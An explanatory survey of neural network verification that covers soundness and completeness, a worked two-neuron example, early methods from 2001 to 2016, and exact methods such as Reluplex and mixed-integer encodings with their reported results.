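# Neural network verification: the families of methods and how they developed

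## What a verifier proves, and what "sound" and "complete" mean

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically how a trained neural network behaves over a whole set of inputs. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and either proves that the property holds for every allowed input, finds an input that violates it, or stops without an answer. A common test case is a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that these networks always give the "clear of conflict" advisory when the other aircraft is far enough away.

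Verification of ordinary software often aims to prove more than this. For a program that computes factorials, one can specify the correct output for every input and prove that the program produces it. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that nobody can do the same for a network that recognises cats, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat, which is why people use a network in the first place. Neural network verifiers therefore prove narrower properties that one can specify. Some methods always reach an answer given enough time, while others are much faster but sometimes cannot decide whether a property holds. Much of the field's history is an attempt to combine these advantages.

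### Networks and specifications

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to every entry of the result. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, layer i computes

zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), starting from z₀ = x.

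Most verification methods assume that σ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. In a classifier, it produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's classification.

The following network is small enough to work out by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

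z1 = x1 + x2

z2 = x1 − x2

y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

The network's first layer is the same as in the worked example in *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), and the rest is simpler. The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5.

This property is a specification, which consists of a set X of allowed inputs, a set Y of acceptable outputs, and the claim that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. Here X is a square and Y is all numbers up to 2.5. Liu and colleagues take X to be a polytope, a region with flat faces, and Y to be either a polytope or the outside of one. This restriction loses little generality, because a finite number of polytopes can approximate any closed and bounded region as closely as needed.

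By far the most common specification is local robustness. Take an input x₀, say a photograph that the network classifies correctly as class c, and a small number ε. Local robustness is the claim that no input within distance ε of x₀ changes the classification:

X = {x : ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε}

Y = {y : y_c > y_j for every other class j}

The norm ‖·‖∞ measures the largest change in any single coordinate, so X contains every image in which each colour value has moved by at most ε. The choice of norm matters because this one makes X a box, with purely linear constraints. A proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one image. Global robustness is a different specification that covers all pairs of nearby inputs, so it compares two runs of the network. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) addresses global robustness and notes that most existing work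 addresses the local version.

Verifiers usually boil the output condition down to one number. For local robustness, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write it as the margin

h(x) = the smallest value of f_c(x) − f_j(x) over all classes j ≠ c.

The network is robust around x₀ exactly when h is above zero on all of X. Any list of linear conditions on the output can be handled the same way, by adding a final layer that computes the worst violation among them. Verification then means checking whether a minimum or maximum crosses a threshold. In the small example, this means checking whether the largest value of y on the square exceeds 2.5.

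### Why testing and attacks are not enough

Running a network on many inputs can expose a failure, but it cannot check the whole input region, which contains infinitely many points. Even if we count only the values that an image file can hold, there are far too many inputs to test. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. If each value may move up or down by at most 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, one image has up to 5³⁰⁷² possible versions, a number with more than two thousand digits.

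An adversarial attack is a more targeted search for a counterexample. The standard one, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from an allowed input, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most reduces the margin, and moves the input back whenever it leaves the allowed region. If the margin reaches zero or below, the attack has found a counterexample, which disproves the property. If the attack fails, that is only weak evidence that the property holds, because the search can get stuck at a local minimum of the margin while a counterexample exists elsewhere.

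Zhou and colleagues built networks to exploit this weakness. For half of the inputs in each dataset, they chose a random perturbation within ε and a random wrong class. They then trained the network on two opposing objectives. One pushed the perturbed input into the wrong class, but only by a small margin, since larger margins made it easier for attacks to find. The other was adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist the perturbations that an attack finds. After training, they ran a stronger attack and discarded every planted counterexample it found. This left 206 real counterexamples in 26 networks, all missed by the attacks. Because they trained these networks to hide counterexamples, the number doesn't show how often attacks miss them in ordinary networks. But the result shows that a strong attack can find nothing even when a counterexample exists, and only a proof over the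 whole region can rule counterexamples out.

Most verifiers run an attack first anyway, because it takes little compute. If the attack succeeds, the verifier doesn't have to attempt a proof that cannot exist.

### Holds, violated, unknown

A verifier can return one of three answers. "Holds" means it has proved the property for every x in X. "Violated" means it has found a counterexample, an allowed input whose output lies outside Y. "Unknown" means it has found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

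Anyone can check a "violated" answer by running the network on the counterexample and looking at the output, but a "holds" answer is harder to check because no single input can confirm it. The rules of VNN-COMP, the yearly international competition for these tools, reflect this difference. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

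A verifier is sound if it reports "holds" only when the property holds. A program must be sound to count as a verifier, but soundness alone is a weak requirement, because a program that always answers "unknown" is also sound. Soundness describes the method as designed, in exact arithmetic, and rounding errors or programming mistakes can make the running program unsound.

Completeness rules out a program that always answers "unknown". A sound verifier is complete if, given enough time and memory, it decides every instance it accepts, either by answering "holds" or by giving a counterexample. The definition is limited to accepted instances because many tools handle only certain kinds of network. A sound verifier is incomplete if, on some instances, it may answer "unknown" however long it runs.

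Suppose a method has proved that y ≤ 3 in the small example and cannot tighten this bound. The bound proves the property y ≤ 4 but leaves y ≤ 2.5 open, because the true maximum could be 2.4 or 2.9. The method should answer "unknown" for y ≤ 2.5, and running it longer would not change that answer.

Papers define these terms differently, and one of the differences can mislead. Liu and colleagues call a solver complete if it never returns "unknown" and is always right when it returns "violated". Their incomplete solvers may therefore return "violated" when the property holds. A solver that computes an enlarged version of the output set returns "violated" whenever the enlarged set extends outside Y, even if the true output set lies inside it. In the example, it would report that y ≤ 2.5 is violated without giving a counterexample. Anyone comparing their results with those of later tools should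 read such an answer as "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls an algorithm complete if it recognises every true property as true. For a sound verifier that always finishes, this definition again leaves no true property undecided.

A complete verifier is guaranteed to decide whether a property holds only if it has unlimited time. In the competition, the time limits for all the instances in one benchmark may total at most six hours, and a timeout scores zero, as "unknown" does. A timeout from a complete tool doesn't show whether the property holds. Unlike an incomplete tool that returns "unknown", a complete tool would eventually settle the question with more computing, but this may take far more than is practical.

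Timeouts are common enough to matter. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers trained to be easy to prove robust. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of the 60,000 runs were still undecided after 1,000 seconds. The worst case was a wide CIFAR-10 network with ε = 2/255, which classified 85.37% of the test images correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust, was 60.28%, and another 14.33% of runs timed out. The true share of images on which this network is both correct and robust therefore lies between 60.28% and 74.61%, and a complete verifier could not narrow that range in 1,000 seconds per image.

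### Where the difficulty comes from

Without the ReLUs, the problem would be easy. A chain of linear maps is itself a linear map, and maximizing a linear function over a region with flat faces is a linear program, which standard solvers can solve quickly even when it is large.

A ReLU is also linear as long as its input keeps the same sign. If the input z is never negative, the neuron is active and outputs z, and if z is never positive, the neuron is inactive and outputs 0. A neuron is unstable if the current bounds allow its input to take either sign over the input region. Each unstable neuron has two cases to consider, so n of them give up to 2ⁿ combinations. Each combination fixes every neuron as active or inactive, which makes the network linear, so a linear program can check the property. Verification is hard because there can be so many combinations. The collision-avoidance networks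 have 300 ReLUs each, which would give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations if all of them were unstable.

2ⁿ is an upper bound because some combinations contradict each other. Adding a third neuron z3 = x1 to the small example gives eight sign patterns, but z1 + z2 = 2·x1, so z1 and z2 cannot both be positive while z3 is negative, or both negative while z3 is positive. That leaves six. In real networks such contradictions can rule out a great many cases, but a verifier has to find them. Katz and colleagues observed that solvers that simply enumerate the cases run into the exponential growth in practice. They also proved the problem NP-complete, which makes a method that is fast on every network unlikely.

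How hard a property is to prove depends on the input region as well as the network. If the square in the example is shrunk to x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25, z1 and z2 both lie between 0.25 and 1.25. Both neurons are then active throughout the region, which leaves a single case, y = 2·x1. This is one reason local robustness at a small ε is much easier to prove than a property over a wide range of inputs.

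How a network computes its function also affects how hard it is to verify. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen wrote Relusplitter, a tool that takes a network and a property and rewrites the network to have more unstable neurons while computing exactly the same function. The rewrite doesn't change whether the property holds, but it gives a verifier more cases to check. Ladner and colleagues include the rewritten networks in the competition as harder versions of old problems.

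### The small example, solved by cases

On the full square, z1 and z2 both range from −2 to 2. Both neurons are unstable, and all four cases occur.

| z1 | z2 | Part of the square | y equals | Largest value of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | x1 ≥ \|x2\| | 2·x1 | 2, wherever x1 = 1 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | x2 ≥ \|x1\| | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | −x2 ≥ \|x1\| | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
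| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | −x1 ≥ \|x2\| | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, for instance, adding z1 and z2 cancels x2 and leaves 2·x1, which is at most 2 because x1 is at most 1. The four parts cover the square, so the true maximum of y is 2 and the property y ≤ 2.5 holds. If the property were y ≤ 1.9, the input (1, 0) would be a counterexample, since it gives z1 = z2 = 1 and y = 2.

Evaluating y at the four corners of the square would have been a quicker proof. A sum of ReLUs with positive weights is convex, and a convex function on a square takes its maximum at a corner. This argument no longer applies if even one of the ReLUs has a negative weight. Trained networks have many such weights, so general-purpose verifiers cannot rely on it.

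Verifiers use three basic operations, which Liu and colleagues call reachability, optimisation and search. Reachability carries the input region through the network layer by layer, computing a set that contains every possible value at each layer, and checks whether the final set fits inside Y. Optimisation writes the network as a system of constraints and looks for the input that comes closest to breaking the property, or breaks it by the most. Search splits the problem into cases, by dividing the input region or by fixing neurons as active or inactive, and handles each case separately. The table above combines search with optimisation, splitting on two signs and then maximising a linear function four times.

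## First proofs about small networks, 2001 to 2016

Some of the earliest proofs about trained networks came from aviation. Radoslaw Zakrzewski worked on aircraft fuel systems at Goodrich Aerospace, where a small network could replace a large look-up table in a fuel gauge. Flight software has to pass strict checks before use, and neural networks had a reputation for being unpredictable. Zakrzewski's *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (2001) showed how to prove a limit on the difference between such a network and the table it replaces.

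His patent on the method, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, argues that only the training is unpredictable. Once the weights are fixed, the network is an ordinary deterministic function, and an engineer can check it without knowing how it was trained.

### Bounding a network between test points

Zakrzewski's method lays a grid over the input region and runs the network at every grid point. It then bounds the output near each point using a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most K·d.

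One of his formulas computes K directly from the weights. It multiplies the size of each hidden neuron's output weight by the length of its input weight vector, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by the steepest slope of the activation function. In the small example from the previous section, both hidden neurons have output weight 1 and an input weight vector of length √2, and the steepest slope of a ReLU is 1, so K = 2√2.

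Suppose the grid points are 0.25 apart, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 points on the square. No input is further than 0.25/√2 from the nearest grid point, so y can exceed its value there by at most 2√2 × 0.25/√2 = 0.5. The largest value of y on the grid is 2, which proves y ≤ 2.5. (This is a slight simplification, because Zakrzewski averaged over all the corners of a cell instead of using the nearest one.)

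This calculation works for ReLUs, but Zakrzewski mainly wanted to bound the error, the difference between the network and the table. Adding the two functions' growth rates gives a valid bound on the error, but a loose one, because it allows for the network rising while the table falls. The patent gets a much tighter bound by also comparing the slopes of the two functions at the corners of each cell:

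error ≤ ē + G·D + ½(K′₁ + K′₂)·D₂

Here ē is the average error at the corners, G is an upper bound on the slope of the error there, and D and D₂ are upper bounds on the average distance and average squared distance to the corners. K′₁ and K′₂ are upper bounds on how fast the slopes of the network and the table can change. G is small if the network fits the table well, and the last term shrinks with the square of the cell size.

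The tighter bound needs a smooth activation function, because K′₁ depends on the activation's second derivative. The logistic function and the hyperbolic tangent, the usual choices at the time, both have bounded second derivatives. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so no finite K′₁ exists for a network that has such a jump in its input region.

If the bounds are too loose, the user can make the grid finer and try again. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. A grid with 9 points per input has 81 points for two inputs, 531,441 for six, and far too many for even a small image. This growth was acceptable for fuel gauging, where one of the patent's examples describes the state of a tank with two attitude angles, the fuel height, the temperature and the acceleration.

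### An enclosure refined by a solver

Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, used a general-purpose constraint solver instead of a grid. Their network has three hidden neurons and predicts the position of a robot arm's hand along one axis from the arm's six joint angles. They trained it on 141 simulated examples in which the position was between −0.35 and 0.35 metres. They tried to prove that its prediction stays within given limits for every allowed combination of joint angles.

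The hidden neurons use the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. No algorithm can decide every formula that contains functions of this kind, so Pulina and Tacchella enclosed the curve in a staircase of boxes, each p wide and p/4 high. The curve stays inside the boxes because its slope never exceeds 1/4. With p = 0.5, for example, any input between 0 and 0.5 gives an output between 0.5 and 0.625, and the solver treats every value in that range as possible. The problem then consists of linear constraints and a choice of box for each neuron.

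Their tool, NeVer, uses the solver HySAT to check whether the enclosed network can exceed the limits. If it cannot, the real network cannot either, because the enclosure contains all of its outputs. If HySAT finds a violation, NeVer runs the real network on the same input. If the real network also exceeds the limits, the input is a counterexample. Otherwise, the violation is spurious and exists only because the boxes are too loose, so NeVer divides p by 1.1 and starts again.

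The same idea works on the small example. A ReLU has a slope of at most 1, so its boxes are p wide and p high. With p = 0.5 and exact equations for z1 and z2, the solver can choose the input (1, 0), where both neurons receive 1, and set each neuron's output to 1.5. This gives y = 3, which violates y ≤ 2.5. The counterexample is spurious because the real network outputs 2 for this input. With p = 0.25, the boxes limit y to at most 2.5, which proves the property.

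Pulina and Tacchella report these results for the robot arm:

| Limits on the output (m) | Result | Passes through the loop | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | violated | 8 | 1.95 |
| ±0.450 | violated | 9 | 3.15 |
| ±0.550 | violated | 12 | 6.87 |
| ±0.575 | holds | 11 | 6.16 |
| ±0.600 | holds | 1 | 0.79 |
| ±0.650 | holds | 1 | 0.80 |

The network was accurate by ordinary standards, with an estimated typical error of 0.024 metres. But for some joint angles it predicted values beyond 0.55 metres in one direction or the other, although no training example went beyond 0.35 metres. The two slowest runs were those on either side of the true limit, where a loose enclosure is least likely to give a definite answer.

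Starting with a very fine enclosure would have avoided the repeated passes but taken much longer. For a network with only three hidden neurons and the easy limits of ±0.65, HySAT needed 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, about 30 seconds with p = 0.05, and about 27 hours with p = 0.005.

Pulina and Tacchella also used spurious counterexamples for training. They added each one to the training data, labelled with the network's own output, and retrained the network inside the loop. The limits they could prove shrank from ±0.575 to ±0.45. When they used the simulator's correct answer as the label, adding two examples was enough to reach ±0.355, while adding random examples helped much less. They had no theoretical explanation for this, and noted that retraining can also make a previously provable limit unprovable.

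Like NeVer, most leading verifiers now try a loose enclosure first and refine it only when it fails to decide the property. The main difference is that NeVer shrank every box of every neuron at once, whereas modern branch and bound splits one neuron or input range at a time. In NeVer, the counterexample triggered a refinement but didn't determine where to refine. A later paper, *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, uses the counterexample to guide the refinement of a smaller network that stands in for the original.

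NeVer's loop is sound but not complete in the sense used here. If the network's true maximum exactly equals the limit, the upper end of every enclosure will be slightly above the limit, and the loop can run forever.

Whether this was the first verification of a neural network depends on how verification is defined. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) credits Pulina and Tacchella, on the grounds that Zakrzewski's approach was analytical and not algorithmic. Pulina and Tacchella co-wrote that survey, and the distinction seems weak, because Zakrzewski's patent includes flowcharts for a program that checks every cell. Their new step in 2010 was to give the network to a general-purpose solver.

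### Where general-purpose solvers gave out

HySAT is an SMT solver (satisfiability modulo theories), a program that decides logical formulas containing arithmetic. A typical SMT solver first treats each arithmetic condition as a true-or-false variable and looks for a combination that satisfies the logic. It then checks whether the arithmetic conditions in that combination can all hold together. If they cannot, it records the conflict to avoid repeating that combination and searches for another. To verify a network, the user asks the solver for an allowed input that violates the property. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds.

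The staircase enclosure adds a lot of logic for such a solver to process, because each box is a separate case. Making the boxes ten times narrower increased HySAT's internal encoding from 599 variables to 5,273, and making them ten times narrower again increased it to 50,774.

*Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers* (Tacchella, 2011) reported that these formulas were also hard for the best SMT solvers of the day, which limited what anyone could verify in practice. Pulina and Tacchella (2012) compared solvers more extensively. According to Leofante and colleagues, the 2012 work also covered new properties, including some restricted to part of the input region, but this line of research remained limited to networks with tens of neurons.

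*Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues, 2015) addressed a harder problem, in which a network controls a physical system. The network has to keep a pole balanced on a cart that moves along a rail. Every 20 milliseconds, it receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and chooses a force to apply. The paper used bounded model checking, which checks whether the system can reach an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. Each extra step adds another copy of the network and of the equations of motion to the formula that has to be solved.

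Their solver, iSAT3, is a successor to HySAT that handles exponentials and cosines directly, by narrowing the interval of possible values for each variable. It didn't need a staircase, but it still performed poorly. iSAT3 discards any new bound that is only slightly better than the old one, to avoid endless tiny improvements, and this leaves the intervals wider than necessary. It also recalculated the same quantities many times, because it processed hundreds of small constraints in an inefficient order. Even when it finished, it could return a box of values that might or might not contain a solution.

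Scheibler and colleagues wrote special solver routines for the network and the cart, so the solver had to reason about only five variables per time step, namely the four measurements and the force. This cut time and memory use significantly, but they could still analyse only short periods. In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Ehlers (2017) notes that their problem was already challenging with 26 nodes.

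That size reflects the whole control problem, so it isn't a general limit for networks checked on their own. But the improvement was a step towards solvers built for neural networks, such as Reluplex in 2017. Progress was slower for smooth activation functions. *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (2022) reported that recent methods could still handle only 20 to 300 nodes, depending on the activation function and the approximations used.

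### Adversarial examples and the demand for proof

Few people worked on the problem for most of this period. A programmer's 2016 blog post, *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, described a search for recent work on verifying interesting properties of networks. The first relevant paper found in the software verification literature was Pulina and Tacchella's, published six years earlier.

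Interest in verification had started to grow by then, largely because of adversarial examples. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image could make an accurate network misclassify it, so high accuracy on test images didn't mean that a network was reliable on almost identical ones. Leofante and colleagues credit this discovery, and the work that followed it, with reviving research on verification.

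Adversarial examples also gave verifiers a new kind of property to prove, local robustness. Zakrzewski could compare his network with a table, and Pulina and Tacchella knew the range in which a robot arm should stay. Image classifiers had no such reference, but local robustness doesn't require one. However, image classifiers could have millions of parameters, while the solvers had difficulty with tens of neurons.

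The other demand for verification came from control systems. Scheibler and colleagues pointed to learned controllers for driving, robots and brain stimulation to treat epileptic seizures, and observed that very few researchers had tried to verify them. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017 were designed for aircraft.

### Measuring robustness inside one linear region

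Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, made the problem manageable for larger image classifiers by not attempting a full proof. They wanted to measure a network's pointwise robustness at an input x₀, which is the distance from x₀ to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. They considered only the combination of active and inactive ReLUs that occurs at x₀, rather than every possible combination. A linear program can then find the nearest counterexample in the region around x₀ where that combination stays the same.

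They used these distances to estimate two statistics for a whole network: how often an input has a counterexample within a given distance, and how close the counterexamples are on average when they exist. They applied the method to a network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and to a 23-layer network for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network was surprisingly fragile. They also found that networks retrained on adversarial examples can overfit to them and so seem more robust than they are.

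Any counterexample found this way is genuine, but another region may contain a closer one. Suppose the small example raises an alarm when y reaches 0.1, and the input is (−0.2, 0). Both neurons are inactive there, and y is 0 throughout the region where they stay inactive, so the linear program finds no counterexample. But changing each coordinate by 0.15 gives (−0.05, 0.15), where z1 = 0.1 and the alarm goes off.

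The method can therefore overestimate a network's robustness but never underestimate it. This makes the bad result for the CIFAR-10 network credible, since the true distances could not be larger than the measured ones. A good result would have been much weaker evidence of robustness because the method, like a failed attack, could have missed closer adversarial examples.

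## Exact methods, 2017 to 2019

From 2017, several groups built verifiers that cover every combination of active and inactive ReLUs possible in the input region, whereas Bastani and colleagues had checked only one. Most of these verifiers treat each ReLU exactly instead of over-approximating it, which makes them complete for ReLU networks.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex looks for values that satisfy a set of linear equations and keep every variable between a lower and an upper bound. It starts from values that satisfy the equations but may break some bounds. It then moves one out-of-bounds variable back, adjusting others to keep the equations true. This may push another variable out of bounds, so simplex repeats the step. The search ends when every variable is within its bounds, or when no allowed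 change can bring some variable back, which proves that there is no solution.

Katz and colleagues represent each ReLU by two variables, its input z and its output r. During the search, variables may temporarily violate their bounds or the constraint r = max(0, z). Reluplex corrects the bounds first, then repairs a violated pair by changing one variable to match the other.

Take the property y ≤ 1.9 in the small example, with the equations z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2 and y = r1 + r2. Any input with y ≥ 2 disproves it, so the search can start with every variable at 0 and a lower bound of 2 on y:

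| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | r1 | z2 | r2 | y | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 2 |
| Raise y to 2, using r1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | r1 doesn't match z1 |
| Raise z1 to 2, using x1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | x1 is above 1, and r2 doesn't match z2 |
| Lower x1 to 1, using x2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | none |

The input (1, 1) is a counterexample, and the search found it without considering any cases separately.

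Repairing one pair can break another, so if there is no counterexample, repairs could go on forever. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair and splits the problem in two when the count reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. In one branch z ≥ 0 and r = z, and in the other z ≤ 0 and r = 0. Since each ReLU needs at most one split along any branch, the search eventually ends.

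Suppose Reluplex is used to prove that y ≤ 2.5 and splits on the first neuron. If that neuron is inactive, y equals r2, which is at most 2. If it is active, the linear constraints still allow y = 3, with x1 = x2 = 1 and r2 = 1, so Reluplex also has to split on the second neuron. Then y is either 2·x1 or x1 + x2, and neither can exceed 2. The proof needs three cases instead of the four in the full table of sign combinations.

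Larger networks offer more opportunities to skip cases. Reluplex keeps recalculating the bounds as it searches, and a ReLU needs no split once the bounds fix the sign of its input. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to fix all the others. Reluplex also traces each contradiction back to the splits that caused it. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but follows from the first five, Reluplex can undo the last three at once.

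### The collision-avoidance study

The 45 networks that Katz and colleagues verified were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft. The networks took up less than 3 megabytes and replaced a look-up table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score.

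Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours per query. Two of the four SMT solvers answered two queries each, and the other two answered none. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds each. Every query had a solution, so the comparison didn't test how well the solvers could prove that none exists.

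They then checked ten properties that the system should have, where the "intruder" is the other aircraft:

| No. | Property | Networks | Result | Hours, finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For a distant, much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a fixed limit | 45 | holds for 41, timeout for 4 | 109.6 |
| 2 | For such an intruder, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | holds for 1, violated for 35 | 23.0 |
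| 3 | An intruder straight ahead and approaching never gives "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds | 7.8 |
| 4 | An intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly, never gives "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds | 3.5 |
| 5 | A near intruder approaching from the left gives "strong right" | 1 | holds | 5.4 |
| 6 | An intruder far enough away gives "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation never gives a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
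| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left" gives "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11.1 |
| 9 | A nearby intruder gives "strong left" even after "weak right" | 1 | holds | 27.7 |
| 10 | A far-away intruder gives "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 5.5 |

The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, an input for which the network's output did not match the look-up table. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable, and the specification was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can score worst after a turn advisory even when the intruder is far away.

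Some of the proofs are also narrower than their descriptions suggest. Properties 6 and 10 each cover one network, and only intruders whose heading is within about 0.01 radians of directly opposite.

Reluplex avoided checking most of the possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. For property 8, on a network with 300 ReLUs, it made 116,697 splits, nested at most 69 deep. Its running time depended heavily on the size of the input region. In a separate test of local robustness, one input took 6 seconds to check at a distance of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

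Ladner and colleagues still use these networks in the 2026 competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Reluplex's finished runs averaged longer than that for every property in the table, and 2.7 hours for property 1. Most of today's tools run on graphics processors, so part of the improvement comes from hardware.

### Networks as integer programs

Another approach is to write the network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and give it to an existing optimiser. Several groups did this at about the same time. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u and output r, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use one binary variable a and these constraints:

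r ≥ 0

r ≥ z

r ≤ u·a

r ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

a ∈ {0, 1}

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force r = z. If a = 0, the first and third force r = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The binary variable a therefore indicates whether the neuron is active. A stable neuron doesn't need a binary variable, because it always satisfies r = z or always satisfies r = 0, and both equations are linear.

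In the small example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons. The constraints for the first neuron become r1 ≥ 0, r1 ≥ z1, r1 ≤ 2·a1 and r1 ≤ z1 + 2·(1 − a1). The second neuron has the same constraints with its own variables, and the solver maximises r1 + r2.

A MILP solver usually begins by letting each binary variable take any value from 0 to 1. Eliminating a from the constraints then leaves

r ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l),

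which is the upper side of the triangle relaxation that Ehlers proposed in 2017. Here it gives r ≤ z/2 + 1 for each neuron, so y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3. This isn't enough to prove y ≤ 2.5, so the solver fixes a1. With a1 = 0, the maximum falls to 2. With a1 = 1 it is still 3, and the solver has to fix a2 as well, which gives a maximum of 2 in both cases. The whole proof takes five linear programs.

Now suppose the only known bounds on z1 and z2 are −10 and 10. The encoding is still exact, but the first bound on y is 11 instead of 3. Fixing a1 = 0 leaves a bound of 6, so the solver has to fix a2 in that branch too, and it solves seven linear programs in total. In a deeper network, loose bounds also loosen the bounds in later layers, so a neuron that is actually stable can appear unstable and need its own binary variable.

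Tjeng and colleagues' tool, MIPVerify, first bounds each neuron's value before activation by interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest possible contributions of the inputs to get the lower bound and the largest to get the upper bound. If these bounds fix the neuron's sign, MIPVerify keeps them, because tighter bounds would not improve the encoding. Otherwise, it tightens them by solving linear programs.

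To measure how much the bounds matter, they removed one feature at a time and verified an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 0.1:

| Version | Mean time for bounds (s) | Mean solving time (s) | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 | 0.08 | 0% |
| Linear programs from the start | 7.66 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Bounds valid for all images, not just those near the input | 1.49 | 56.47 | 0.47% |
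| −M and M in place of l and u, with M the larger of −l and u | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 3.00% |

The third row leaves out a one-time calculation of about an hour. The last row shows that even a correct bound can slow verification if it ignores the difference between l and u. Three earlier MILP verifiers used this symmetric form.

It also casts doubt on the comparison between Reluplex and Gurobi. Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi an encoding with one very large constant M in place of the bounds. This encoding is even looser, which probably contributed to Gurobi's poor results.

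### What MIPVerify could decide

Tjeng and colleagues measured adversarial error, the share of test images that a network misclassifies either unchanged or after some change within ε. A range in the table means some images were still undecided after 1,200 seconds. All five networks classify MNIST digits, with ε = 0.1. Each was trained for robustness, either by adversarial training or by one of two methods that minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss.

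| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Mean time (s) | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, linear-programming bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 | 2.73–2.74% |
| Small convolutional, linear-programming bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 | 4.38% |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 | 4.21–7.21% |
| Two hidden layers, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 3.7 | 9.74% |
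| One hidden layer, semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 312.4 | 14.36–30.81% |

The number of unstable neurons predicts the verification time much better than the total number of neurons. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one with more unstable neurons took almost 40 times as long. The number of classes left to check also affects the time. MIPVerify can ignore a wrong class if the bounds show that its score can never be the highest. It ruled out more than six of the nine wrong classes on average for the fast convolutional networks, and none for the slowest network in the table.

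Exact answers also showed how far earlier bounds were from the true values. For one small convolutional network at ε = 0.4, a PGD attack showed that the adversarial error was at least 39.22%, and an earlier proof method showed that it was at most 62.49%. The true value was 48.98%. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues also found that the best distance an incomplete method could certify was less than half the true distance to the nearest counterexample.

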